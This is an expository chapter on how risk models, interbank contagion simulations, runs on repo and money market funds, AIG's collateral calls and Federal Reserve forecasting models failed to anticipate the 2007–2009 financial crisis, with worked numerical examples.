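The clearest case of forced selling early in the crisis involved funds that held mostly ordinary shares. On August 7, 2007, hedge funds that used computer models to pick shares began losing money faster than they ever had. They were "market-neutral", meaning they bought some shares and sold others short in equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. By the following week, the press was reporting that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% that month. These were the losses that Goldman's finance chief described as 25-standard-deviation moves.

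The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought the previous day's losers and shorted the previous day's winners, using this formula for the position in each share:

position = −(share's return yesterday − average return yesterday) / N

N is the number of shares, about 3,600 in 2007. If shares rose 1% on average, the strategy shorted a share that had risen 3% and bought an equal amount of one that had fallen 1%. It made money when the previous day's moves partly reversed and lost money when they continued. Moves continue when somebody is selling a large portfolio over several days, so losses on the strategy are a sign of such a sale.

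Khandani and Lo also had to guess how much the funds had borrowed. Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into similar trades. Funds that wanted to keep up their old returns had to borrow more. To match the 1998 return in 2006, a fund needed leverage (its long and short positions added together, divided by its capital) of nearly 8:1. The table compares the strategy's returns at the standard 2:1 leverage and at 8:1 with those of the S&P 500.

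| August 2007 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The strategy's loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations, based on its volatility in 2006, and Friday's gain was 11.4. Cutting risk was the prudent response to such losses, but a fund that sold everything on Thursday night would have lost about 24%, compared with about 5.5% for one that kept its positions at 8:1 leverage all week.

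Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large market-neutral portfolio was sold off quickly, perhaps by a firm that needed cash because of losses on mortgages or other credit. Closing its positions pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of those they had shorted. The other funds then cut their own positions, by choice or because their lenders required it, and caused Thursday's losses.

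The quality of the funds' stock-picking hardly mattered. Suppose many funds bought every share with an odd identification number and shorted every share with an even one. The strategy is pointless, but if one big fund quickly closed its positions, all the others would lose money. The actual funds chose shares less arbitrarily, but they held similar portfolios because they had looked for patterns in the same historical data, often with the same commercial software.

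Several details support this account. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in shares can't explain the first losses. Some of the worst results came from medium-sized companies, which suited such funds best because the largest companies offered little profit and the smallest were hard to trade. Most importantly, prices rebounded on Friday. There would have been no reason for this if the patterns the funds relied on had stopped working for good.

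The same simulation showed almost no distress in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management ran into trouble. A test on that crisis would therefore have suggested that the strategy was safe from trouble in credit markets. But by 2007 far more money was in strategies of this kind, the funds had probably borrowed more, and more firms traded both credit and shares.

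In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions and dated the start of the selling earlier. Their simulations suggest that funds began unwinding such portfolios in July. A short burst of selling followed on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday, August 6, from the opening until 1 p.m. Beginning on August 8, traders who normally profit by buying from hurried sellers temporarily withdrew. The daily simulation had missed Monday's selling and showed a gain for that day.

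All of this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions or their lenders' records, and their first study used one very simple strategy without trading costs. They thought a forced sale likely but couldn't rule out that several managers had independently decided to reduce their borrowing in early August, without realizing how many others held the same shares. Either way, the losses came from the funds' own trades, so the case against their risk models is much the same.

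Those models also relied on volatility measurements that the funds' own trading had probably helped to lower. Buying losers and shorting winners dampens price swings, and as these strategies grew, the low measured volatility seemed to justify more borrowing. When the funds stopped trading this way, they no longer dampened price swings, and volatility rose.

### Slow VaRs and fast lenders

O'Brien and Szerszen studied five large US banks and found that their VaRs moved together far more closely during the crisis than before it. This partly fits the many accounts of the crisis that blame VaR for joint selling, in which rising volatility raises every bank's VaR and all of them have to sell at once. But the VaRs rose over months, and O'Brien and Szerszen doubted that such slow changes could produce the strong feedback that earlier theories predicted. Those theories had assumed that VaR tracks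 current market conditions.

Out-of-date market data and long windows of past prices explain the slow response of banks' VaRs better than asset sales do. A bank's total VaR depends on what it holds as well as on volatility, so a bank that sold assets promptly to stay within its limit would report a flat VaR, which an outsider could mistake for slowness. Such sales may explain a little of the pattern, but the banks' losses kept exceeding their VaRs, so the figures were too low even for the positions the banks still held.

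The finding contradicts only part of the theory. If v adjusts slowly, the second column of the first table in this section is wrong for the early months of the crisis, but the first column still applies. A bank at its limit that loses a quarter of its equity has to sell even if its risk model shows no increase in risk. But a bank whose VaR is well below its limit doesn't have to sell, and underestimating VaR makes it appear even further below the limit.

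Margin calls and pressure from lenders fit the speed of events better. A lender can ask for more margin the next morning, and in August 2007 the selling happened within days. The timing in Adrian and Shin's data is consistent with this. The banks' leverage fell most steeply in the second half of 2008, and the volatility implied by option prices on their shares, which reflects what investors expect, peaked that December. VaR per dollar of assets didn't peak until June 2009, when most of the selling was over. Adrian and Shin's earlier paper, *Liquidity and Leverage* (2007), had found that securities dealers expanded and shrank mainly by changing how much they borrowed through repo, where lenders can change the terms quickly.

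But the statistics are inconclusive. Among the eight large banks, quarterly changes in leverage were more strongly correlated with the cost of insuring against the banks' default (−0.52) than with changes in VaR per dollar (−0.33), as one would expect if nervous lenders determined how much the banks could borrow. For the five investment banks alone, the two correlations are nearly equal in the earlier version of the paper (−0.51 and −0.56). In regressions for those five that include VaR, the volatility implied by options does not help explain leverage any further.

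Judging by the timing, lenders and falling equity most plausibly drove the fast selling of 2007 and 2008. VaR limits seem to have mattered more before the crisis, when years of low readings let banks expand, and afterwards, when high readings discouraged them from buying again. To test this properly, researchers would need to know which limit constrained each bank on each day, but the published accounts don't include that information.

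### When a faster risk model makes things worse

The banks' VaRs were slow to adjust, which may even have helped to stabilize the system. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) simulates a market with one bank and one fund. The bank estimates volatility from past returns and borrows more when the estimate is low. The fund doesn't borrow, and tends to buy when the price is below its fundamental value and sell when it is above. With parameters roughly matched to real data, the model produces a long, calm boom followed by a crash about every 10 to 15 years.

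Systemic risk in the model falls sharply when the bank adjusts its leverage more slowly. This conflicts with the advice from studying one bank at a time. With a GARCH model, each bank would have detected the rising risk sooner in 2007, but if every bank had responded at the same time, they would have had to sell into the same falling market.

Aymanns and colleagues also looked for the leverage rule that minimizes risk for a given average amount of borrowing. For a small bank that has little debt and faces large outside shocks, the best rule resembles Basel II and cuts leverage when volatility rises. For a large or heavily indebted bank, the best rule is closer to constant leverage. This fits Danielsson and Shin's point that a trader too small to affect prices can treat risk as roulette. Raising leverage when volatility rises isn't safe either, because it can start its own feedback loop.

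The model also suggests that the housing collapse may have only triggered a crash that leverage and risk management had already made likely. Aymanns and colleagues accept that they can't prove this. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the mortgage losses described earlier, which were large enough to cripple several banks by themselves.

Ioffredi, Marmi and Tanzi (2026), in *Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics*, extended this type of model to several banks that own the same asset. Each bank updates its estimate of the asset's variance, σ², as a weighted average:

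new estimate = ω × old estimate + (1 − ω) × latest variance

The bank then sets its leverage in proportion to 1/σ. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, represents the bank's memory. The latest variance is higher when banks have borrowed more, because their borrowing makes the asset's price swing more. With the parameters in the main simulations, volatility is twice as high at a leverage of 51 as at a leverage of 1.

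When the banks have long memories, their leverage settles at a steady level. With shorter memories it swings back and forth, and with very short ones it can become chaotic, even though the simulations contain no outside shocks. The numbers are only illustrative, since the steady level of leverage is about 81, well above even UBS's before the crisis.

When one bank is much larger than another, the larger bank's memory determines how both behave. If the large bank's leverage swings erratically, the small bank's will too, even if the small bank has a long memory, because the large bank's trades move the price of the asset they both hold.

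## Bank runs and unknown links between firms

Banks can harm each other even when they own different assets, because they lend to each other. Before the crisis, researchers at central banks studied this danger with simulations in which one bank's failure caused losses at the banks that had lent to it, which could then fail too. The simulations seldom produced many failures. Lehman Brothers' failure in September 2008 brought much of the financial system to a halt, yet no major institution failed because of what Lehman owed it.

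### Falling dominoes

A domino simulation needs a table of how much each bank has lent to every other bank. The researcher makes one bank fail and assumes that its lenders lose a fixed share of their loans to it, called the loss given default. Any lender whose loss exceeds its equity fails too. The researcher then adds up the losses from all the failed banks, looks for new failures, and repeats the process until no more banks fall. After banks A and B have failed, for example, bank C fails if

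loss given default × (loan to A + loan to B) > C's equity

Suppose A fails and its lenders lose 40% of what they lent it. B has equity of 8 and lent A 10, so it loses 4 and survives. C has equity of 3 and lent 5 to A and 5 to B. It loses 2 on A and also survives, so the simulation stops there.

Now suppose that B also owns 100 of the securities that A owned. A's administrators sell theirs in a fire sale, the price drops by 5%, and B loses another 5.

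| | B's equity | C's equity |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 3 |
| After the losses on A | 4 | 1 |
| After the fire sale | −1 | 1 |
| After C's loss on B | −1 | −1 |

Both banks fail, although nobody has changed a figure in the table of loans.

Upper (2007), in *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, surveyed simulations of this kind for the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. The survey came out on August 22, 2007, thirteen days after BNP Paribas froze its funds. Upper found that contagious defaults were unlikely but could destroy a large part of a banking system.

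In the worst case, the failure of one bank in Belgium, Italy or Britain could bring down other banks with 16% to 20% of the system's assets. The figure for Germany was 76%, but it fell to 15% once the researchers allowed for the guarantees that protected many German banks. It fell below 10% if banks could offset what they owed each other. Simulations for Sweden and Hungary showed little danger.

Part of this variation came from poor data. A system of 100 banks has 9,900 possible lending links, but balance sheets give only 200 totals, two for each bank: its lending to other banks and its borrowing from them. Researchers often filled the gap by assuming that every bank spread its loans as evenly as possible, although real banks lend to a limited set of partners. Upper expected this assumption to make contagion look less likely, because many lenders share each loss, but more destructive once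 it starts.

### What the simulations left out

In most of the simulations, a single bank failed without warning and for no stated reason, but banks usually get into trouble together, after a shock that hits many of them. In simulations of the Austrian system that included common shocks, banks failed mainly because of losses on their ordinary customers. Contagion was rare, but much more likely when the shock had already weakened the other banks.

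The simulated banks also took no steps to protect themselves, such as cutting a troubled borrower's credit, refusing to renew its loans, hoarding cash or selling assets. Nor did the simulations include depositor runs or government intervention. Most also ignored delays in recovering money, even though a bank may need cash within days. Creditors of Herstatt, a German bank that collapsed in 1974, had recovered 72% of their claims by 1999.

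Jeannette Müller's simulation of all Swiss banks calling in their loans to each other at once shows how much these omissions could matter. The survey *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reports that all the banks were solvent at the start, but about a fifth of them, with just over half the system's assets, could not pay immediately. As their defaults spread, banks with almost 90% of all assets ran out of cash, while banks with just under 5% became insolvent. A simulation that counted only insolvencies would have missed most of these defaults.

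Upper had listed these gaps in 2007 and warned against using the simulations to run stress tests or choose policy in a crisis. By 2011 he still knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks. That is weak evidence of safety, because governments had often rescued large banks before anyone could see whether such losses would cause failures. The simulations did not predict the crisis and, as far as Upper knew, played no significant role in officials' decisions during it.

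### Lehman Brothers

Lehman had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives contracts, according to Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*. Early estimates put creditors' recovery at about 21% of $362 billion in valid claims, a loss of roughly $286 billion. Creditors appear to have eventually recovered somewhat more.

Upper points out that the major institutions that lost money on Lehman may have survived only because of huge government support. The cost of insuring Lehman's debt against default had risen for months before it failed, so its lenders had time to react, and their reaction made the failure more likely. At the end of May 2008, Lehman's US brokerage was borrowing $80 billion in tri-party repo, in which a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender and looks after the collateral. By September 19, four days after the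 parent company filed for bankruptcy, this had dropped to $650 million. A domino simulation leaves out the run before a failure because it starts at the moment of failure.

Lehman's managers avoided planning for bankruptcy, partly because they feared that planning for it would cause it. The court-appointed examiner later reported that the abrupt filing may have cost creditors as much as $75 billion, partly through lost derivatives claims. Fleming and Sarkar also mention an opposing view, that counterparties had initially overstated their claims and the estate lost little on derivatives. Either way, a creditor's loss depended on how Lehman failed, so no fixed loss given default could have captured it.

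Some links that looked dangerous turned out to be harmless. Investors had reportedly bought and sold $400 billion of default protection on Lehman's debt. An auction valued the debt at 9.75 cents on the dollar, so sellers owed over 90 cents for each dollar they had insured. Yet the Cleveland Fed's *How Well Does Bankruptcy Work When Large Financial Firms Fail* (2011) reports that the settlement had no material effect on markets. Many sellers had also bought protection, so much of the total cancelled out, but outsiders could see only the total before the settlement.

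It is hard to say how much of the panic was due to Lehman. The Cleveland Fed counts nearly two dozen disruptive events in September 2008. It concludes that nobody can separate the effects of Lehman's losses, the bankruptcy process, and the shock of seeing the government let a firm fail when investors had expected a rescue. Upper puts more weight on uncertainty about who was exposed to Lehman and to other weak firms. He doubts that even the best simulation of the time would have predicted the damage, but thinks good data on the large investment banks' exposures might have reduced the uncertainty.

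### The run on the Reserve Primary Fund

Lehman's failure directly brought down one of its lenders, the Reserve Primary Fund. This money market fund held Lehman's commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies sell to investors. The fund was not a bank, so it did not appear in any of the simulations. On September 16 it announced that its shares were worth 97 cents, making it only the second money market fund ever to fall below a dollar a share.

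A bank with equity could have absorbed a loss of 3%, but a money market fund had no equity and promised to buy back shares at a fixed price of $1. Suppose a fund with 100 shares and $100 of assets loses $2. Each share is now worth 98 cents, but the first investors to leave still get a full dollar. If they cash in 50 shares, they take $50, and the remaining 50 shares are worth $48, or 96 cents each. Anyone who suspects even a small loss therefore has a reason to leave at once. Economists had explained bank runs in a similar way since Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of them in 1983.

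The run spread to other funds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found that investors withdrew from funds known to have lent to Lehman, including Wachovia's Evergreen Investments. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later explained how the damage reached General Motors, in remarks reproduced by the trade publisher Crane Data. When Lehman's commercial paper went bad, investors ran from money market funds. The funds then stopped buying commercial paper, and companies that borrowed in that market had trouble raising cash.

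Direct loans still mattered in this chain because they helped investors decide which firms to run from. Similarly, a study of a failed Indian cooperative bank found that banks that had lent more to it suffered larger withdrawals by their own depositors. A table of loans could therefore help researchers predict a run if they also modeled how depositors react to news of a loss.

Upper finds it hard to imagine that a researcher without hindsight would have included the $1 share price in a simulation. That is probably true, but it is a less convincing defense of leaving out runs altogether, since the theory of bank runs was 25 years old and Northern Rock had suffered a run in 2007.

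### What AIG's model measured

The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps on the super senior tranches of CDOs, the same kind of tranche on which UBS lost heavily. It used a model built by Gary Gorton, a former finance professor at the Wharton School, to decide which deals to insure. Andrew Forster, an executive at the AIG unit that sold the swaps, described the model in *Testimony of Andrew Forster Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Forster, 2010).

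The model began with the agencies' rating of each bond in the CDO. It lowered some ratings, assumed that investors would recover less than usual after a default, and used default rates from a recession worse than any since the Second World War. It then calculated how thick the junior tranches had to be to make losses on the super senior tranche very unlikely, and AIG added a further cushion. According to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014), an earlier version of the study cited below, AIG aimed to be 99.85% confident of suffering no losses.

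The model estimated defaults but not what the tranches would sell for. This mattered because many of the swaps required AIG to hand over cash as collateral when the market value of the insured tranche fell, even if every borrower was still paying. Salmon (2008), in *How AIG Failed*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that AIG knew the model did not measure future collateral calls or write-downs. It seems nobody had asked Gorton to model these.

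Many of the contracts also had a threshold that depended on AIG's own credit rating. Suppose AIG has insured a tranche with a face value of 100 and must post collateral only for the part of a fall beyond 8. If the price drops to 85, AIG posts 7. If a rating agency then downgrades AIG and the threshold disappears, AIG has to post a total of 15, although nothing about the tranche has changed. The extra collateral drains AIG's cash and makes another downgrade more likely.

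Goldman Sachs and other buyers began asking for collateral in about July 2007. The contracts allowed a poll of dealers to settle price disputes, but Forster testified that by that autumn there was no longer a market for such tranches. The two sides often compromised on a payment without agreeing on the price. The table uses 2008 figures from the published paper, *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015).

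| Date | Collateral demanded ($ billion) | Collateral posted ($ billion) | Shortfall ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| September 12 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| September 15 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| September 16 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

All three rating agencies downgraded AIG on September 15, and the demands rose by $8.6 billion between the second and third dates.

A second run hit AIG at the same time. Its life insurance companies lent bonds to banks, usually for a month, in exchange for cash. AIG had invested 65% of that cash in securities exposed to house prices, mortgages and other consumer debt. When the banks returned the bonds, AIG had to repay the cash, but it could not sell the securities at an acceptable price. On September 15 alone it paid out $5.2 billion.

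Important links were hard to see even inside a single company. The two parts of AIG had made opposite decisions about housing. The swaps unit decided around the end of 2005 to stop taking on subprime risk because lending standards were getting worse. After 2005, the business that lent out the bonds bought mortgage securities faster.

### Was AIG's model right about defaults?

AIG's managers often called the insured tranches "money good", meaning they would eventually pay in full. A vehicle set up by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought most of them in late 2008 for about 47% of face value. By October 2014, write-downs on them had reached 12% of their original value, and about a third of the principal was still outstanding. McDonald and Paulson therefore reject the managers' claim.

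Even so, the eventual losses look much smaller than the fall in price. They were also far below the losses on mortgage CDOs as a whole, on which investors were expected to lose about two-thirds of their money. The model was too optimistic about defaults, but the collateral calls caused damage years before most of the write-downs appeared.

McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG had problems with solvency as well as liquidity. It lost about $21 billion in 2008 on the securities it had bought with the banks' cash. Without the money that the government rescue made available, eight of its eleven largest life insurance companies would have ended the year with negative capital.

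They also ran what amounts to a domino test by asking how much the main buyers of the swaps would have lost if AIG had defaulted on September 16. These banks could have kept the collateral they already had, so their direct loss would have been the collateral AIG hadn't yet posted.

| Bank | Missing collateral ($ billion) | Share of the bank's equity | Asset sales needed to restore leverage ($ billion) |
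|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | 4.2 | 7.6% | 128.1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.5 | 5.4% | 58.5 |
| Merrill Lynch | 1.0 | 2.7% | 23.6 |
| UBS | 1.0 | 2.4% | 43.0 |
| DZ Bank | 0.7 | 7.0% | 47.4 |
| Rabobank | 0.6 | 1.3% | 11.7 |

None of the six banks would have lost even a tenth of its equity, so a domino simulation would have stopped after the first round. But if all six had sold assets to return to their previous leverage, they would have had to sell a total of $312 billion during a panic. The calculation is rough, since the banks could have raised capital or accepted higher leverage. It also leaves out AIG's $20 billion of commercial paper, more than three times as much as Lehman had, and the risk of another run on money market funds.

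### The dispute over repo

In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), Gorton and Andrew Metrick argue that the panic was a bank run in the repo market, in which the depositors were firms. Their main evidence is the rise in haircuts, the repo market's term for lenders' margins. In trades between dealers, the average haircut on securitized debt rose from about zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. A dealer that had financed $100 billion of these bonds entirely with repo would have had to find almost $50 billion elsewhere or sell bonds, and selling could set off the margin spiral described earlier.

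A haircut is a price, so it does not show how much lending took place. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) measured the amounts in *Sizing Up Repo*, using the records of money market funds and firms that reinvest cash from lending securities. These lenders' repo loans against privately issued asset-backed securities fell almost to zero, as in a run. But the total decline was only $182 billion, much less than the decline in asset-backed commercial paper, the type of debt that had funded IKB's vehicle, and it was concentrated among a few dealers. This evidence suggests that the main run was in commercial paper.

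In *Who Ran on Repo?* (2012), Gorton and Metrick looked at a wider group of lenders and estimated that net repo lending to US banks and securities dealers shrank by about $1.3 trillion between the second quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. They attributed the decline mainly to foreign institutions, hedge funds and other lightly regulated lenders, whose loans do not appear in the records of money market funds. However, their total includes loans backed by safe collateral as well as by risky bonds, and some of the decline came from dealers that had sold assets and needed to borrow less.

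The $182 billion is the firmer figure for the lenders it covers, but a larger run by lenders who did not report is still possible. The concentration on a few dealers may matter more than the total, because repo could have been a minor part of the whole panic and still have caused a firm such as Lehman to fail.

### When banks can't see the whole chain

*Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (Caballero and Simsek, 2013) shows how banks can panic even though each knows exactly whom it has lent to. A simplified version has ten banks in a ring, each lending to the next. Bank A's losses exceed its equity by 20, and every other bank can absorb 8. The bank that lent to A loses 8 and passes on 12 to its own lender, which loses 8 and passes on 4. The third lender absorbs that 4, so the other six banks are safe.

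But the six banks outside the path of the loss don't know they are outside it. A's lender knows it is in trouble. Each of the other eight banks can see that its own borrower isn't A, but not whether that borrower has lent to A or is further removed from it. The model represents Knightian uncertainty by assuming that these banks prepare for the worst case, so all eight hoard cash and sell assets, although only two of them are in the path of the loss. Prices drop because the banks that would normally buy cheap assets are selling instead. If the lower prices reduce the loss each bank can absorb from 8 to 4, the original loss of 20 hits five banks instead of three.

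If A's excess loss had been 6, its lender could have absorbed all of it. The other banks would have known they were safe without knowing anything about the rest of the ring. This could explain why banks suddenly seemed to lack information that they had not needed before. The assumption that every bank prepares for the worst is strong, and real banks can also use rumors, credit ratings and market prices. Still, the model fits the autumn of 2008 better than a domino simulation does, because healthy banks cut their lending before they had lost anything.

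Whether many links or few are safer depends on the size of the shock. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) prove this for a class of lending networks in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. Suppose again that every bank has equity of 8, and compare a failed bank that owes money equally to ten banks with one that owes it to only two. In the second case, the two lenders have not borrowed from the other eight banks, so any loss beyond the lenders' equity falls on their outside creditors.

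| Loss to lenders | Ten lenders | Two lenders |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 each, none fail | 10 each, both fail |
| 100 | 10 each, all ten fail | 50 each, both fail |

Dense links absorb a loss smaller than the lenders' combined equity, 80 in this example, but spread a larger one. As on the Millennium Bridge, experience below the threshold is a poor guide to what happens above it, and the links that made the system look safe may later spread the damage. The result takes the network as given and leaves out fire sales and panic, so it can't show how close the system of 2008 was to its threshold.

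### What regulators can see now

Regulators have since made many of the direct links visible. US money market funds report their holdings every month, and dealers report derivatives trades to central databases. In 2024 the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, adopted a rule requiring large firms to report daily on repos arranged privately between two parties, the part of the market that Gorton and Metrick could only estimate.

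Lending through firms outside the banking system is harder to follow. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2025, the International Monetary Fund warned that many US and European banks have exposures to such firms that exceed their core capital, the condition under which a domino simulation can produce contagion. Since the end of 2024, larger US banks have had to report these loans by type of borrower, such as mortgage lenders or private equity funds. Supervisors can therefore see which types of firm a bank lends to, but not who else has lent to the same fund or what the fund has done with the money.

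The bankruptcy of First Brands, an American maker of car parts, in September 2025 showed how little even lenders may know. The company had borrowed heavily, often from investment funds, against its customers' unpaid invoices. After it filed, its advisers began investigating whether it had pledged the same invoices more than once.

Better records would still not show how firms will behave. To find out, the Bank of England asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, hedge funds and other firms what they would do in a severe market shock, then compared their answers. In its final report in November 2024, the Bank found that some firms were counting on repo loans that banks would not be willing to make. In December 2025 it began a similar exercise on private equity and private credit.

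## Central banks' economic models and forecasts

Central banks used models of the whole economy to estimate how a shock would affect output and jobs. *Housing and the Monetary Transmission Mechanism* (Mishkin, 2007) used the Federal Reserve's main model to simulate a 20% fall in US house prices over 2007 and 2008. In the simulation, output after three years was only 0.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. House prices actually fell by slightly more than 20%, though over a longer period, and output fell by 4.3%.

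### How a shock reaches output in FRB/US

The Fed has used its main model, FRB/US, since 1996, according to the Federal Reserve's *FRB/US Model*. *The FRB/US Model* (Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider, 2014) describes a version from after the crisis, but its main links between interest rates and spending were already in the version that Mishkin used.

1. Investors expect the overnight rate to stay higher for some time. The rate on each type of bond or loan equals the average overnight rate they expect over its life, plus a premium, so mortgage and corporate rates rise too.
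2. Firms and home buyers invest less because borrowing costs more. Share prices fall because future profits are worth less today when interest rates are higher.
3. Households with savings gradually spend less as their wealth and expected income fall. Other households spend whatever they earn each quarter, so they cut back as soon as their income drops.
4. Firms produce less and hire fewer people, which lowers incomes again.
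5. Output and inflation fall, and a rule that stands in for the Fed's decisions brings the overnight rate back down.

At its lowest point, output is about 0.4% below its normal path if people form their expectations from past patterns, but only 0.1% below if they understand the model completely.

Banks play no part in these steps. In the model, trouble in the financial system can affect output only by changing interest rates, premiums or asset prices. A firm can always borrow at some interest rate, and no bank ever refuses a loan because its own lenders have withdrawn their money.

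### How a DSGE model works

The core of a basic DSGE model fits into three equations. Write y for output, π for inflation and R for the central bank's interest rate, each measured from its normal level, and E for what people expect next quarter:

y = E(y) − (R − E(π)) + d

π = E(π) + 0.1 · y

R = 1.5 · π + 0.5 · y

In the first equation, households spend less if they expect a weaker economy or if the interest rate is high compared with expected inflation, and d is a shock to demand. In the second, firms raise prices more slowly when business is poor. The third is the central bank's rule. The numbers are illustrative.

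If d drops to −3 and everyone knows it will then halve every quarter, output falls to 2.5% below normal, inflation falls to 0.5 points below normal, and the central bank cuts its rate by 2 points. All three gaps then halve every quarter, so a year later output is less than 0.2% below normal. A banking crisis can enter this model only as a value of d that the economist chooses, and nothing in the equations can turn a small shock into a bank run.

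Central banks used much larger models. *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide, 2014) describes one that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007, in which investment, wages and prices adjust slowly. The model has no banks or defaults, and borrowing costs equal the safe interest rate plus a gap that moves at random.

The structure of FRB/US is based more on past data and less on theory than that of a typical DSGE model. FRB/US also allows for some effects that are out of proportion to their causes, such as those that arise when the Fed can't cut its rate below zero, but not for those of a market that suddenly stops working.

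### What a fall in house prices was supposed to do

House prices affect spending in FRB/US mainly through household wealth. In the version Mishkin used, each dollar of lost wealth eventually lowers yearly spending by 3.75 cents, whether the loss is on houses or on shares. If a 20% fall in house prices reduced household wealth by $4 trillion, spending would eventually drop by $150 billion a year, or about 1% of the US economy at the time. But in the model, households adjust their spending slowly, and the Fed cuts interest rates in the meantime.

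Mishkin also tried a version with stronger housing effects. He doubled the effect of housing wealth on spending, made it work one and a half times faster, and let past price rises affect the cost of owning a home:

cost per dollar of housing = (1 − t) · i − g + δ

Here t is the owner's tax rate, i the mortgage rate, g the expected yearly rise in house prices and δ the rate at which the building wears out. With a 25% tax rate, a 6% mortgage, 2% wear and an expected gain of 2%, the cost of owning is 4.5% a year. If buyers stop expecting a gain, it rises to 6.5%. If homebuilding responded as strongly as it does in FRB/US, it would then fall by more than a tenth.

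The table shows the largest effects of the 20% fall, compared with a forecast in which it doesn't happen.

| Version of FRB/US | Output if the Fed follows its usual rule | Output if the Fed responds as well as possible | Unemployment if the Fed responds as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.5% | −0.25% | +0.1 points |
| Stronger housing effects | −1.5% | −0.5% | +0.2 points |

The results look mild because spending takes years to react, which gives the Fed time to respond. Mishkin, then a Fed governor, warned that following such models blindly would be dangerous. He pointed out that FRB/US left out some of the ways house prices affect the economy, and that the boom in subprime lending resembled earlier lending booms that had ended badly. Yet he thought the financial system was in good health and concluded that central banks had the tools to limit the damage.

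### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Monetary Policy during the Financial Crisis*, Kohn and Sack (2018) compared what happened with the forecasts that Fed staff had written for the committee that sets interest rates. Donald Kohn was the Fed's vice chairman during the crisis. The two forecasts of peak unemployment in the table come from *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* (Bernanke, 2018).

| Date of forecast | Situation | Forecast of unemployment |
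|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Months of strain in lending between banks | A rise to 4.9% |
| March 2008 | Collapse of Bear Stearns | Just over 5.5% at the end of 2009 |
| August 2008 | Growing doubts about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | A peak below 6% |
| October 2008 | After Lehman's failure and AIG's rescue | A peak of about 7.25% |

Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. Almost all private forecasters made similar mistakes.

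*The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011) reviews the record of the New York Fed's forecasters. In October 2007, they expected the economy to grow by 2.6% in 2008. Past forecast errors implied a 70% chance that growth would be between 1.3% and 3.9%. The economy instead shrank by 3.3%, according to the official estimate available in 2011.

That comparison is a little harsh, because the first official estimates for 2008 had shown only a slight fall. Forecasters also had bad data. The figures available in August 2008 showed the economy growing at a rate of 1.75% in the first half of the year, and only later revisions showed that it was already shrinking. Unemployment figures change little after publication, so they make a fairer test. In April 2008, the New York Fed's forecast of the unemployment rate at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, an error equal to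 more than 6 million unemployed people.

Potter calculates that this would be a six-standard-deviation error if forecast errors followed a normal distribution, an assumption he calls erroneous. Kohn and Sack describe a nearly identical error, in the March 2008 forecast, as about four standard deviations. Much of the difference arises because Kohn and Sack used several decades of past errors, while Potter used errors since 1986, mostly from the "Great Moderation", an unusually calm period for the US economy. *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession* (Ng and Tambalotti, 2012) examines how far this calm had made the recession look nearly impossible. Banks that measured VaR in quiet markets had made the same mistake of judging risk from a calm period.

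The New York Fed's staff saw that the risks were mostly on the downside, but until November 2008 they put the probability of a recession as deep as the actual one at no more than 15%. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised them, pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that suffered depressions. Allowing for this evidence from a longer record raised the probability to about 50%, just as a longer record made the warning from Löffler's house-price index much clearer.

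Potter lists three failures. The staff had found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, and he thinks they should have acted on weaker evidence. They had paid too little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance, partly because they assumed that markets were efficient. They also underestimated how much the financial system and the rest of the economy could weaken each other. He thinks complacency after the long period of stability was a bigger failure than any of these.

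### Giving the model the right inputs

Kohn and Sack asked the Fed economist Bob Tetlow to test how much of the error came from not foreseeing the turmoil in financial markets. He took the FRB/US forecast from December 2006 and added the shocks that later hit seven financial variables, including corporate and mortgage borrowing costs, share prices and other household wealth. Unemployment in the model then rose by a little more than 2 percentage points, whereas actual unemployment rose by at least 5 points, and much faster.

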